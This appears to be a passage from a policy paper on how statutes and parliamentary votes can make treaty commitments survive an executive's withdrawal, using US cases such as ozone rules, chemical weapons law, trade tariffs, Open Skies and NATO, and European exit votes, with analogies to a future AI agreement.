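The need for a second law can also delay performance. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the main implementing act until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the government lacked the domestic powers to carry out its treaty duties in full.

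### Hathaway's argument and Bradley's reply

Hathaway argues that congressional-executive agreements are more reliable than Article II treaties, even though treaties need more votes in the Senate. One reason is that a single statute can approve the agreement and make the necessary changes to domestic law. The other is that a president who withdraws from the agreement cannot undo the legislation. The president speaks for the United States abroad, and so can tell the other parties that the country is leaving, but the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that repealing a statute takes the same steps as passing one. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008), she gives the example of a statute that lowers tariffs under an agreement and forbids raising them again without a new statute, even if the agreement has ended.

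That article was part of an exchange on the legal blog Opinio Juris with David Golove and Marty Lederman. Golove and Lederman object in *Do Congressional-Executive Agreements Establish More Reliable Commitments Than Treaties?* (2008) that Congress usually approves an agreement without enacting its substance. When Congress does pass implementing rules, they argue, those rules ordinarily lose their purpose and lapse when the agreement ends. They add that Congress could just as easily write a lasting statute to accompany a treaty, and that a former partner would still think the United States unreliable if it kept the rules only as a favour.

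The last objection is strongest when a partner wants a duty it can enforce, and weaker when the partner mainly wants certain conduct to continue. A country worried about the ozone layer benefits from an American ban on chemicals that deplete it, whether or not the United States owes that country a duty to keep the ban.

In *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, Bradley (2018) challenges other scholars' claim that a president who can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally cannot do the same with a congressional-executive agreement. These scholars reason that leaving such an agreement amounts to repealing a statute. Bradley replies that these agreements are more than statutes, because Congress cannot bind the country internationally without the president. He compares the law approving a trade agreement to the Senate's resolution approving a treaty, which does not stop a president from withdrawing.

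He also points to past practice. President Eisenhower ended a trade agreement with Ecuador in 1955 without claiming Ecuador's consent. The United States joined the International Labour Organization under a 1934 statute, and the Ford administration began its withdrawal in 1975 without asking Congress. *Unilateral Executive Withdrawal* (2023) takes a narrower view, arguing that Congress's advance authorisation of an agreement does not imply that the president may withdraw from it alone.

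Bradley accepts that a president who withdraws from a congressional-executive agreement may be "stuck with the implementing legislation" until Congress repeals it, but notes that the same is true of treaties. He and Hathaway therefore agree on what matters most to a foreign partner: the president can probably leave either kind of agreement unless Congress has limited that power, and what survives withdrawal depends on how Congress wrote the statute. Congressional-executive agreements still have a practical advantage, because they always involve legislation in which Congress can include lasting duties.

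A statute that only authorises membership binds a state much less after withdrawal. President Carter took the United States back into the International Labour Organization in 1980, again without a new vote, probably because the 1934 authorisation was still in force. The law made it easier to return but did not oblige the United States to do anything while it was outside.

### Ozone: rules that stand on their own

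The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Congress put the American phase-out into Title VI of the Clean Air Act in 1990. Title VI set dates to end production of the main groups of chemicals, from 2000 for most of the worst ones to 2030 for their less harmful substitutes. Where Title VI and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must also speed up the American schedule if the protocol's members tighten theirs, which they can do without a new round of ratifications.

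If a president withdrew the United States from the protocol, these production limits would continue to bind American companies. Other countries would lose their legal claim against the United States but would still benefit from the ban.

Many companies replaced the chemicals banned under Title VI with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could not use Title VI to make companies that had already switched to HFCs replace them. Courts can block an agency from stretching an old statute to fit a new agreement, so the phase-down of HFCs needed a firmer legal basis.

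In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which orders the EPA to cut the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by 85% by 2036. President Trump signed it, although he never sent the Senate the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that covers HFCs. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. For almost two years, American companies had faced a statutory phase-down that the country had no international duty to carry out. The AIM Act's requirements did not depend on joining the amendment and would not end if the United States left it.

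This order also probably made ratification easier, since domestic law already largely met the obligation senators were voting on. The AIM Act had strong support from American manufacturers that had invested in substitutes for HFCs. Those manufacturers would have reason to oppose repeal, because it would let competitors keep selling the older chemicals.

Even the AIM Act leaves some choices to the executive. The EPA must enforce the overall reduction in HFCs, but it may decide whether to ban them in particular products, such as new air conditioners. A later administration could relax those bans by regulation without Congress's approval, but the overall limit would stay in place.

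### Chemical weapons: a ban without its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 makes it a crime for people and companies to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use chemical weapons. The act contains its own definition of a chemical weapon, so the crime does not depend on whether the United States belongs to the convention. If the president withdrew from the convention, a company that made nerve agent for use as a weapon would still be breaking federal law.

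The act's provisions on inspections are less durable. They give international inspectors access to American chemical plants, but the convention's organisation sends those inspectors and would have no right to do so once the United States had left. Even while the United States is a member, the president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. After an exit, other governments would have to rely on American officials to enforce the ban and report any violations honestly.

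A criminal law is also a weak restraint on the government that enforces it. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and is unlikely to charge officials for carrying out a weapons programme the president has approved. The ban would therefore protect partners better against private production than against a new state programme, which they would probably fear most after an American withdrawal.

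An AI agreement could face the same difficulty. Suppose a statute limited the computing power used to train an AI system and applied to companies but not to the military. If the president withdrew from the agreement, the limit on companies would remain, but foreign inspectors would lose access to data centres. Rival states could no longer check whether companies obeyed the limit, and they would have no assurance about military projects.

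### Trade: statutes that end with the agreement

The United States has fourteen comprehensive free trade agreements with twenty countries. Bradley reports that most of the acts Congress passed to implement them, including the one for South Korea, cease to have effect when the agreement does. For some other agreements, the Trade Act of 1974 keeps the agreed tariff rates in place for a year after termination, unless the president restores the higher rates sooner.

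Congress has a good reason to write trade statutes this way. It lowers American tariffs in exchange for lower tariffs abroad, and would lose bargaining power if it kept American tariffs low after the exchange ended. Keeping a limit on AI development after withdrawal could raise the same objection, because few legislators would want to restrain American companies while foreign rivals faced no such limit.

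The law approving the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was less clear. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service's *The President's Authority to Withdraw the United States* concluded that the act would probably survive a presidential withdrawal. Some provisions would end if a country ceased to be a NAFTA member, but it interpreted them as referring to Canada or Mexico leaving. Letting the president end parts of a statute by withdrawing might conflict with the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling against the Line Item Veto Act, which had let presidents cancel individual spending items. Bradley disagrees, arguing that Congress can make a law depend on a future event, such as a later withdrawal. The question was still unresolved when NAFTA was replaced in 2020.

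The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994, which approved American membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), gives Congress a vote on leaving. Every five years, after a report on membership, any senator or representative can introduce a joint resolution withdrawing Congress's approval. The House rejected such resolutions by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005.

This procedure does little to protect partners from a president who wants to leave. It lets Congress start an exit but does not expressly require a president to win a vote before leaving. Under the act, Congress's approval ends only if such a resolution becomes law, which a court might treat as evidence that Congress expected membership to continue. But approval of membership does not by itself keep tariffs low.

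### Tariffs on trade-agreement partners

A president can undo much of a trade agreement's value without leaving it or repealing any law, as American tariff policy since 2025 has shown. Before 2025, most U.S. trade with Canada, Mexico and South Korea was duty-free under their agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). President Trump then used several older statutes to impose tariffs on these and other partners.

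| Statute | What it requires | How the administration used it |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A national emergency | Tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, then on most of the world, in 2025 |
| Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act (1962) | A finding that imports threaten national security | Tariffs on steel, aluminium, cars and car parts in 2025 |
| Section 122 of the Trade Act (1974) | An end after 150 days unless Congress extends the tariffs | A 10% global tariff that expired on 24 July 2026 |
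| Section 301 of the Trade Act (1974) | A finding of unfair foreign trade practices | Tariffs on most imports from 24 July 2026 |

The emergency tariffs applied to some free trade partners, although the administration soon exempted goods that complied with NAFTA's successor, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorise any tariffs, and the government had to refund importers (Wiseman 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*).

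The administration rebuilt most of the tariffs under other laws. It turned first to Section 122 and in June proposed Section 301 tariffs on sixty economies, according to the Atlantic Council's *Can Section 301 effectively replace IEEPA?* (2026). Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reported that new tariffs of 10% and 12.5% took effect on most imports when the temporary ones expired. The administration justified the new tariffs by citing forced labour abroad. Australia has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2005, and its trade minister called the tariffs "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026).

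In August the administration announced 50% tariffs on a list of Canadian products, including those that met USMCA's conditions. It postponed them the day before they were due, while trade talks continued (CFIB's *Canada-U.S. Trade*). In November it proposed further tariffs on fourteen economies over excess industrial production. A newer trade deal would cap South Korea's rate at 15%, according to Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap for Korea, Japan* (2026). Most Korean goods had entered duty-free under the earlier agreement, which Congress had approved.

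The implementing acts could not prevent this because Congress had separately given the executive broad powers to raise tariffs. The acts also bar private lawsuits over breaches of the agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Trade Agreements and U.S. Tariff Laws* (2025), an importer can argue in an American court that a tariff exceeds the president's statutory powers, but not that it violates a trade agreement. The challenge to the emergency tariffs succeeded on the first kind of argument.

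International remedies were weak as well. WTO panels had already ruled in 2020 against Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods and in 2022 against those on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed both rulings to a body that could no longer hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so the rulings never took effect.

Requiring a legislative vote on exit would not have helped Canada or South Korea, because the United States could raise tariffs without leaving the agreements. They would have needed a clause in the tariff statutes that exempted trade-agreement partners or required Congress to approve each increase. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring that approval.

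The Supreme Court's ruling shows that statutory limits can bind a president when someone harmed by a breach can sue. But the protection was incomplete, because the court removed one source of authority and the administration had others available within months.

### Writing a statute that lasts

A durable statute needs to impose the duty itself, as Title VI does, rather than tie it to American membership. Federal extradition law takes the other approach, since its provisions on surrendering suspects apply only while an extradition treaty with the other country exists. Congress could address worries about one-sided restraint by suspending a duty when foreign rivals break their own limits. The duty would then survive a withdrawal by the president alone, but American companies would not have to observe limits that their rivals had abandoned.

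The duty also has to be specific and mandatory. A statute that orders an agency to issue a fixed and declining number of permits leaves a new administration less discretion than one that lets the agency regulate when it sees fit. Congress should check whether older laws give the president a way around the duty, since broad emergency or national security powers could undermine an AI statute much as they undermined trade agreements.

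An agency has to carry out the rule, and its funding is usually more fragile than its mandate because annual funding stops if Congress does nothing, while the statute remains in force. The EPA, for example, has a clear mandate, technical staff and decades of experience with ozone-depleting chemicals, but it still needs money to use them. Fees paid by regulated companies can make an agency less dependent on annual votes if the statute lets it spend them without further approval. Congress can also prevent the country from meeting its obligations. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, two laws from the 1990s forced the United States to stop paying its dues, even though it remained a member.

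Private lawsuits can help when an administration does not want to enforce the law. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue companies that violate Title VI, and sue the EPA if it fails to perform a mandatory duty. Congress extended the same rights to the AIM Act. The chemical weapons act gives the public no comparable right to enforce its ban, and the trade acts expressly rule out suits over breaches of the agreements. Such suits would work under an AI statute only if outsiders could learn about violations, so Congress might also need to require public reports and protect whistleblowers.

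Industries that profit from a rule can defend it after the government that made it has left office. Makers of substitutes for HFCs stand to lose sales if the phase-down ends. An AI agreement might create similar supporters among companies that sell security or monitoring equipment. Leading AI developers might support a licensing system if it protected them from new competitors, but a strict limit on their most advanced systems would give them a strong reason to lobby for repeal.

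Finally, the statute should have no sunset (a date on which it expires unless Congress renews it). A sunset means that supporters have to assemble the votes for renewal, instead of opponents having to assemble the votes for repeal, and a single chamber can end the rule by failing to act. The 10% global tariff ended this way in July 2026, because Section 122 allowed it to last only 150 days without an extension from Congress.

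## When a legislative check on exit is ignored or bypassed

A law against leaving an agreement protects partners only if the executive obeys it. A president who lacks the votes to leave can withdraw anyway, or can remain a member and stop doing what the agreement was for. The United States has withdrawn in defiance of a statute once, when it left the Treaty on Open Skies in 2020. Congress has since passed a stronger law to protect NATO membership, but a president can still abandon much of the alliance's purpose without leaving it.

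### The Open Skies withdrawal

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It took effect in 2002, and a member can leave six months after giving notice. By 2019 the Trump administration was considering withdrawal, accusing Russia of illegally restricting flights. The House of Representatives tried to bar the Defense Department from spending money on an exit. The Justice Department objected that Congress had no power to restrict the president in this way, and Congress settled for a milder rule. It required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving the other members notice, and to confirm that leaving served national security and that they had consulted those members. Trump signed the rule into law but wrote that he would follow it only where it was consistent with his exclusive powers.

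On 22 May 2020 the secretaries gave Congress both confirmations, and the administration notified the other members of the Open Skies Treaty without waiting the required 120 days. The United States left the treaty on 22 November. If the administration had waited, it could not have given notice before 19 September or left before 19 March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) points out that skipping the delay ensured that the United States would be out before the new term began.

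The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, had approved this course. In *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), OLC argued that only the president conducts diplomacy and carries out treaties, which includes using a treaty's exit clause, and that Congress therefore may not even delay a withdrawal. OLC also knew of no treaty that Congress had kept in force against a president's wishes.

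The Congressional Research Service replied in *OLC* (2021) that no court had ever found the president's power over treaty exit to be exclusive. But the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion matters to foreign partners even if it is wrong. Executive officials treat the office's opinions as binding, so those who would send a withdrawal notice have standing advice that they may disregard Congress. The Biden administration left the opinion in place.

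Congress took no formal action against the administration for ignoring the rule, and nobody sued. The Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the administration had broken the law, but his Republican counterpart in the Senate supported the withdrawal. Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, suggested that the other members pause the treaty a minute before the deadline so that President-elect Biden could cancel the exit after taking office. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*), but the members did not adopt it.

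Biden had condemned the withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, citing Russian violations (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Will Not Rejoin Open Skies Treaty*, 2021). President Putin approved Russia's exit the following month.

This is only one case, and an easy one for the president. Congress had asked for a delay rather than a vote, and when the Senate approved the treaty in 1993, its committee expected little direct benefit to the United States. Leaving a major alliance would meet far more resistance. But the administration ignored even a mild rule when obeying it would have left the final decision to a successor, which is when a partner most needs the rule to be obeyed.

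### Why a court may never rule

American courts may never consider whether a treaty exit was lawful, so a partner cannot rely on them to stop an unlawful one. In the 1979 case over the Taiwan defence treaty, four Supreme Court justices treated exit as a political question, one that judges should leave to the president and Congress. Justice Powell provided the fifth vote for dismissal on the narrower ground that Congress as a whole had not opposed the president.

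A statute that forbids exit would answer Powell's objection. In a 2012 dispute over passports, the Supreme Court held that judges can decide whether a foreign affairs statute is constitutional. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, a think tank in a NATO country, therefore sees a substantial possibility that a court would hear a challenge to an American exit from NATO (*The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*).

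Finding someone entitled to sue may be harder, because American courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a specific injury, and leaving a treaty mostly harms the country in general. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* summarises a July 2026 meeting at which lawyers and congressional staff looked for plausible plaintiffs. They considered the Americans whom NATO employs directly, perhaps fewer than a hundred people, and defence contractors, who are reluctant to sue the current administration.

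Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as an institution, but a chamber that authorised a lawsuit would have a better chance. The Senate's version of the 2023 NATO law authorised one in advance, but negotiators dropped that provision before the final vote. Anderson (2024), in *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*, calls this omission the law's main gap. Anderson, who first proposed such a law, warns that party loyalties could prevent Congress from authorising a suit after a president has acted.

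These obstacles help determine e, the chance that the executive leaves after the legislature refuses. Let a be the chance that the executive defies the refusal, s the chance that someone entitled to sue does so, m the chance that a court then decides the dispute, and r the chance that it rules against the exit in time and the executive complies. Then

e = a(1 − s × m × r)

As an illustration, if a is 0.6, s is 0.5, m is 0.7 and r is 0.6, then e is 0.47, and the executive gets its way after almost half of all refusals. If Congress authorised a lawsuit in advance and so raised s to 0.9, e would fall to 0.37. If the prospect of losing in court also deterred some presidents from trying, and so lowered a to 0.4, e would fall to 0.25. The prospect of a lawsuit can therefore lower e even if nobody files one, provided the president believes somebody would.

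### The law against leaving NATO

Congress wrote a much stronger rule for NATO in 2023, with Democratic senator Tim Kaine and Republican senator Marco Rubio as lead sponsors. The president may not suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. No federal money may support an unapproved exit, and the president must notify Congress at least 180 days before acting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), this appears to be the first American statute to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. A president seeking approval would probably choose an act of Congress, which needs a House majority and usually sixty senators, over Senate consent, which needs sixty-seven if all are present.

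Soon after the law passed, the United States had a president who talked openly of leaving NATO. In April 2026, angry that allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran, Trump said he was "absolutely" considering withdrawal. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Rubio, by then his secretary of state, said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with NATO. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that by October senior officials were saying there were no plans to leave NATO.

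The law may not explain why the United States has stayed in NATO, since Trump reportedly also considered leaving in his first term, when no such law existed, and stayed. There are still reasons to think that bypass is less likely than it was for Open Skies. The NATO law is a flat prohibition backed by a ban on spending, which gives each chamber of Congress a separate ground for suing, and the alliance has strong support in both parties. However, OLC's 2020 reasoning would also excuse a president from the NATO law, and several participants in the Brookings meeting doubted that the administration would respect the 180-day notice period.

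### Staying in without performing

A president who dislikes NATO may not need to leave it to avoid defending its members. Article 5 of the treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but obliges each to take only "such action as it deems necessary". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025), American senators pressed for this loose wording in the 1940s so that Congress would have a say in how the country responded to an attack. The same wording now gives a reluctant president wide discretion over how much help to send.

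The 2023 law forbids suspending the treaty, but Anderson explains that "suspending" is a technical term for a formal step under international law. It does not cover most of the ways a president could weaken the alliance.

| Action | Does the 2023 law forbid it without approval? | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Giving notice of withdrawal | Yes | The treaty requires a year's notice |
| Formally suspending the treaty | Yes | International law on suspension |
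| Removing troops from Europe | No | A certification to Congress if numbers stay below 76,000 |
| Leaving the post of ambassador to NATO empty | No | Another statute requires an appointment |
| Blocking NATO's exercises and decisions | No | Mainly political |
| Sending little or no help after an attack | No | Article 5, which leaves the choice of action to each member |
| Saying that the United States might not defend an ally | No | Mainly political |

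Troops are the clearest example. In June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a six-month review of American forces in Europe (Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside*, 2026). The administration has denied reports that it plans to withdraw as many as 40,000 troops, saying it has not made a final plan.

Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon cannot keep fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days without certifying to Congress that it has consulted the allies, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Congress wants to stop Trump troop withdrawal from Europe* and the German Marshall Fund's *The 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The administration must also assess the effect on American security. Like the Open Skies rule, this requires the executive to explain its decision but not to win a vote.

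A president's statements can damage an alliance as much as troop cuts can, and no statute can make his commitment sound convincing. James Lindsay argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026) that NATO works because members and adversaries believe that the allies will fight for one another. A president who says he will not honour the commitment can cripple the alliance without leaving it. President Macron of France complained in April that daily doubts about a commitment empty the alliance of its substance.

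One participant in the Brookings meeting reported that European governments worry less about a formal exit than about the United States making NATO unworkable, for instance by refusing to fill key posts or by preventing a European response to Russian aggression. A court order would be little help, because the treaty requires so few specific acts that an administration could obey the order and still leave the alliance unable to function.

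Blocking a US exit from NATO could even leave the allies worse off. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so an unwilling United States could obstruct the other members if it stayed, whereas they could reorganise and act without it if it withdrew. As with the tariffs on trade-agreement partners, the executive can remove much of a treaty's value while the country remains a member.

An AI agreement could reduce this danger by setting duties that others can check, such as admitting inspectors to listed data centres within a fixed number of days. Its members could also agree that a state loses its vote if it fails to perform these duties.

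### The NATO Shield Act

Some members of Congress want a stronger procedure for formal exits. On 24 September 2026, Democrat Jimmy Panetta and Republican Joe Wilson introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House. It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to submit a report on the legal basis, strategic reasons and likely consequences. Any action to withdraw would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill would also bar spending on an unapproved withdrawal and speed up congressional votes and court review.

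The bill had not become law by early December 2026 and does not appear to have received a vote. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both houses pass it first, and even then the president could veto it.

Even if the bill passed, its effect would be modest. The 2023 law already forbids withdrawal without approval, so the 30-day limit would mainly matter as a deadline. It would expire about eleven months before the treaty's one-year notice period ends, giving the allies and the courts that time to treat the notice as void. The 72-hour rule would be hard to enforce because outsiders rarely know when a president starts considering something. Faster court review would help only a plaintiff who was entitled to sue. As Raufoglu describes it, the bill deals with withdrawal, so a president could still weaken the alliance without leaving it.

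### What an unreliable check is worth

A notice rule can delay a treaty exit even if a president might ignore it. Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, and the NATO treaty requires one year's notice to leave. To complete an exit while in office and obey the 180-day rule, he would have to notify Congress by late July 2027. If he ignored that rule, he could wait until January 2028 to give notice under the treaty. He could not shorten the treaty's notice period in the same way, because the exit would have no effect for the other members until the year was over. A partner that doubts American domestic law will constrain a president should therefore ask for a longer notice period in the treaty itself.

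European governments that learned of a withdrawal eighteen months ahead could also use the time to replace some American equipment and commanders, though far from all of them. An open breach of a statute would itself be a warning, because it is much easier to see than a gradual loss of interest. The breach would also make withdrawal politically harder for the president, because members of his party who might tolerate a policy they dislike would have to defend breaking a law that many of them voted for.

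An exit that breaches domestic law can be easier for a later president to undo. The World Health Organization has maintained that the United States has not validly withdrawn, because American law makes withdrawal conditional on paying outstanding dues. Participants in the Brookings meeting asked whether NATO could take a similar position under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. That would stretch the article, which concerns consent to join a treaty, but a judgment from an American court would strengthen the case. A new president could also declare on the first day in office that the country had never left.

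If that failed, the new president might be able to rejoin without another Senate vote. Jean Galbraith developed this theory, and the law professor David Koplow discusses it in *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, a post that Krepon published in 2020. Nobody has properly tested it, and after the Open Skies exit neither the other members nor Biden used the opportunity that the violation of the statute gave them.

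A sceptic would say that a rule the executive rejects is worse than no rule, because partners may rely on it. In the earlier example of a partner with much to lose, joining was worthwhile if the rule always held, but not if the executive bypassed half of the legislature's refusals. A partner that wrongly trusted the rule could therefore join at a loss. An unenforced rule can also weaken later ones. Courts consider past practice when they divide powers between the president and Congress, so each breach that Congress tolerates gives the next president a better argument.

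This objection is strongest for partners that make large, irreversible concessions in return for the rule. It applies less to NATO's European members, who had relied on the alliance for decades before Congress passed the law and do not seem to have mistaken it for a guarantee. Congressional staff at the Brookings meeting said that explaining the law to allies had taken patience. For partners like these, even a check that fails half the time is an improvement, as long as they keep preparing for an exit.

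A partner can also learn from how the executive responds to such a law. Trump objected to the Open Skies rule in writing five months before he ignored it. The Biden administration debated whether to question the NATO law when it passed and decided to say nothing. Lawyers could now cite that silence as evidence that the executive had accepted the law. A later president can disavow that silence, but a partner negotiating a new agreement could ask for something firmer, such as a public statement from the president that the limit on exit is constitutional and a formal withdrawal of OLC's 2020 opinion.

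## Parliamentary votes on exit under governments with secure majorities

Tsebelis's absorption rule implies that a required vote on exit should add little protection when the government controls parliament, though the size of the majority matters. When Hungary's parliament voted in May 2025 to leave the International Criminal Court, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party and its ally held 135 of the 199 seats. A united opposition would have needed 36 of those members to change sides to win. In Latvia, where the coalition held 52 of 100 seats that year, two defections would have been enough to block a bill.

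The table covers recent European parliamentary votes on treaty exit, and one exit that Turkey's president ordered without a vote. The landmine treaty is the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The Istanbul Convention is a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women and domestic violence.

| State and treaty | Government's share of seats | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Days from announcement to vote | Outcome by December 2026 |
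|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, EU (2017) | 51% | 494–122 | 129 | Left in January 2020 |
| Turkey, Istanbul Convention (2021) | About 56%, with an ally | None | – | Left in July 2021 |
| Latvia, landmines (2025) | 52% | 66–14–2 | 29 | Left in December 2025 |
| Lithuania, landmines (2025) | About 61% | 107–0–3 | 51 | Left in December 2025 |
| Hungary, ICC (2025) | 68% | 134–37–7 | 47 | A new parliament reversed the exit in time |
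| Estonia, landmines (2025) | About 51% | 81–1 | 78 | Left in December 2025 |
| Finland, landmines (2025) | 54% | 157–18 | 79 | Left in January 2026 |
| Poland, landmines (2025, lower house) | About 53% | 413–15–3 | 99 | Left in February 2026 |
| Latvia, Istanbul Convention (2025) | 52%, but the coalition split | 56–32–2 | 35 | Still a member |

For the Baltic states and Poland, the count of days starts on 18 March 2025, when their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty. Latvia's government never proposed leaving the Istanbul Convention, so the count for that convention starts in late September, when parliament sent an opposition bill to committee (The Baltic Times, *PM instructs welfare minister to report on what has been done*, 2025).

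Every parliament that voted on exit approved it. Even so, Hungary still belongs to the ICC and Latvia to the Istanbul Convention, partly because of the time the procedure took.

### Agreeing and obeying

Members of parliament may approve an exit because they want to leave or because their leaders tell them to. A rough way to tell the difference is to subtract the government's seats from the votes for exit. This gives the minimum number of votes from outside the government, and ministers cannot discipline opposition members.

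At least 49 votes to leave the landmine treaty came from outside the government in Finland, about 29 in Estonia, 21 in Lithuania, 14 in Latvia and about 170 in Poland. All five states border Russia, which never joined the treaty, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine most of their politicians came to believe that their armies might need mines. These votes are consistent with a working legislative check, because a legislature with a veto is supposed to consent when it shares the government's reasons for leaving.

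Five states still left the treaty within a few months. When a new danger persuades both ministers and legislators to favor exit, the chance of consent (q) is close to 1, so requiring a vote hardly lowers the risk of exit. An agreement on advanced AI could face the same problem if a state outside it seemed to be taking the lead, because opposition politicians would probably be as alarmed as the government.

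Hungary's government needed no opposition votes to leave the International Criminal Court. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes in favor of Hungary leaving International Criminal Court* (2025) reports that the deputy prime minister submitted the bill on 3 April, the day the government announced its decision. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán was then hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for whom the court had issued an arrest warrant. Orbán himself had signed the court's founding treaty in 1999. Members of his party may sincerely have come to share his new view of the court, but a party-line vote cannot show whether they did.

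Knowing whether members voted out of conviction or obedience helps a foreign partner predict how they will respond to the next leader. Members who voted out of conviction may resist a later leader who wants to leave a treaty they support or rejoin one they wanted to leave. Obedient members will follow the leader in either case, so their past votes for a treaty are weak evidence that they would defend it.

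The British vote of 2017 is harder to classify. About three-quarters of members of parliament (MPs) had supported staying in the EU before the 2016 referendum, in which 52% of voters chose to leave. Theresa May's government planned to give notice of withdrawal without asking parliament, but in January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an act of parliament to do so. The House of Commons passed the bill fifteen days later. Labour, the main opposition party, instructed its MPs to support it, and 52 of them defied the instruction in the final vote.

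At least 165 of the votes came from members outside the government, many of whom still thought leaving was a mistake. Cross-party support therefore does not prove that a legislature agrees with an exit on its merits. Many members believed they had a duty to carry out the referendum result, which is a respectable reason to vote against one's own judgement. Because of this belief, the referendum had largely settled the question before the vote that the court required. A treaty partner that relies on a legislature's known preferences should consider whether a referendum could override them.

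### How two months mattered in Hungary

Hungary notified the United Nations on 2 June 2025 that it was withdrawing from the International Criminal Court. Under the court's founding treaty, an exit takes effect one year after the notice arrives, so Hungary was due to leave on 2 June 2026 (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2025). In April 2026 Orbán lost an election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to keep the country in the court.

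Magyar's government had only weeks to act. De Ruiter and Racz (2026) report in *Hungarian lawmakers vote to reverse exit from ICC initiated by Orbán* that he submitted a bill to reverse the exit on a Monday in late May and rushed it through parliament, which approved it by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions. All 133 supporters belonged to his party, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*. A former minister from Orbán's party objected that the deadlines left no time for a substantive debate. Hungary withdrew its exit notice on 29 May, four days before the exit would have taken effect (United Nations, *Hungary*, 2026).

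The two votes went in opposite directions, but in each, a prime minister with about two-thirds of the seats got what he wanted. Hungary stayed in the court because of the election and the notice period, and parliament's power to refuse had no effect.

However, the time the first vote took may have been decisive. Sixty days passed between the government's announcement and its notice to the UN. If Orbán could have given notice on the day of the announcement, Hungary would have left on 3 April 2026, before Magyar took office. The new government could then have rejoined the court, but only after a gap in membership.

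This was partly luck. If a government starts an exit at a random point in a four-year term, a one-year notice period gives a 25% chance that a scheduled election will come before the exit takes effect. Adding 60 days raises that to 29%. A government can avoid the risk by starting early in its term, and a majority can pass a law in days, as Magyar's did. IntelliNews' *Hungarian lawmakers approve withdrawal from ICC* cites reports that Orbán had considered leaving since the court's prosecutor requested the warrant for Netanyahu in May 2024. If he had started the exit that summer, Hungary would have left long before the election.

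Membership in the International Criminal Court also constrained Hungary less than it might have. Hungary's parliament approved the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, in 2001, but the country never promulgated it as domestic law. Hungary did not arrest Netanyahu during his visit, and the court's judges found in July 2025 that it had broken its obligation to do so.

### Latvia's vote against its own prime minister

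Latvia's attempt to leave the Istanbul Convention reverses the usual picture, in which the executive wants to leave and the legislature might refuse. Latvia First, an opposition party, proposed the exit, and Prime Minister Evika Siliņa opposed it. One of her coalition partners, the Union of Greens and Farmers, sided with the opposition. Bortoletto (2025) reports in *Latvia wants to withdraw from Istanbul Convention against violence against women* that the bill passed on 30 October after a 13-hour debate, only two years after the same parliament had ratified the convention.

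Giving a parliament power over exit can therefore make exit more likely if members can start the process without the government. A rule meant to protect membership should require both the government and the parliament to agree to leave. Under such a rule, Siliņa could have stopped the bill.

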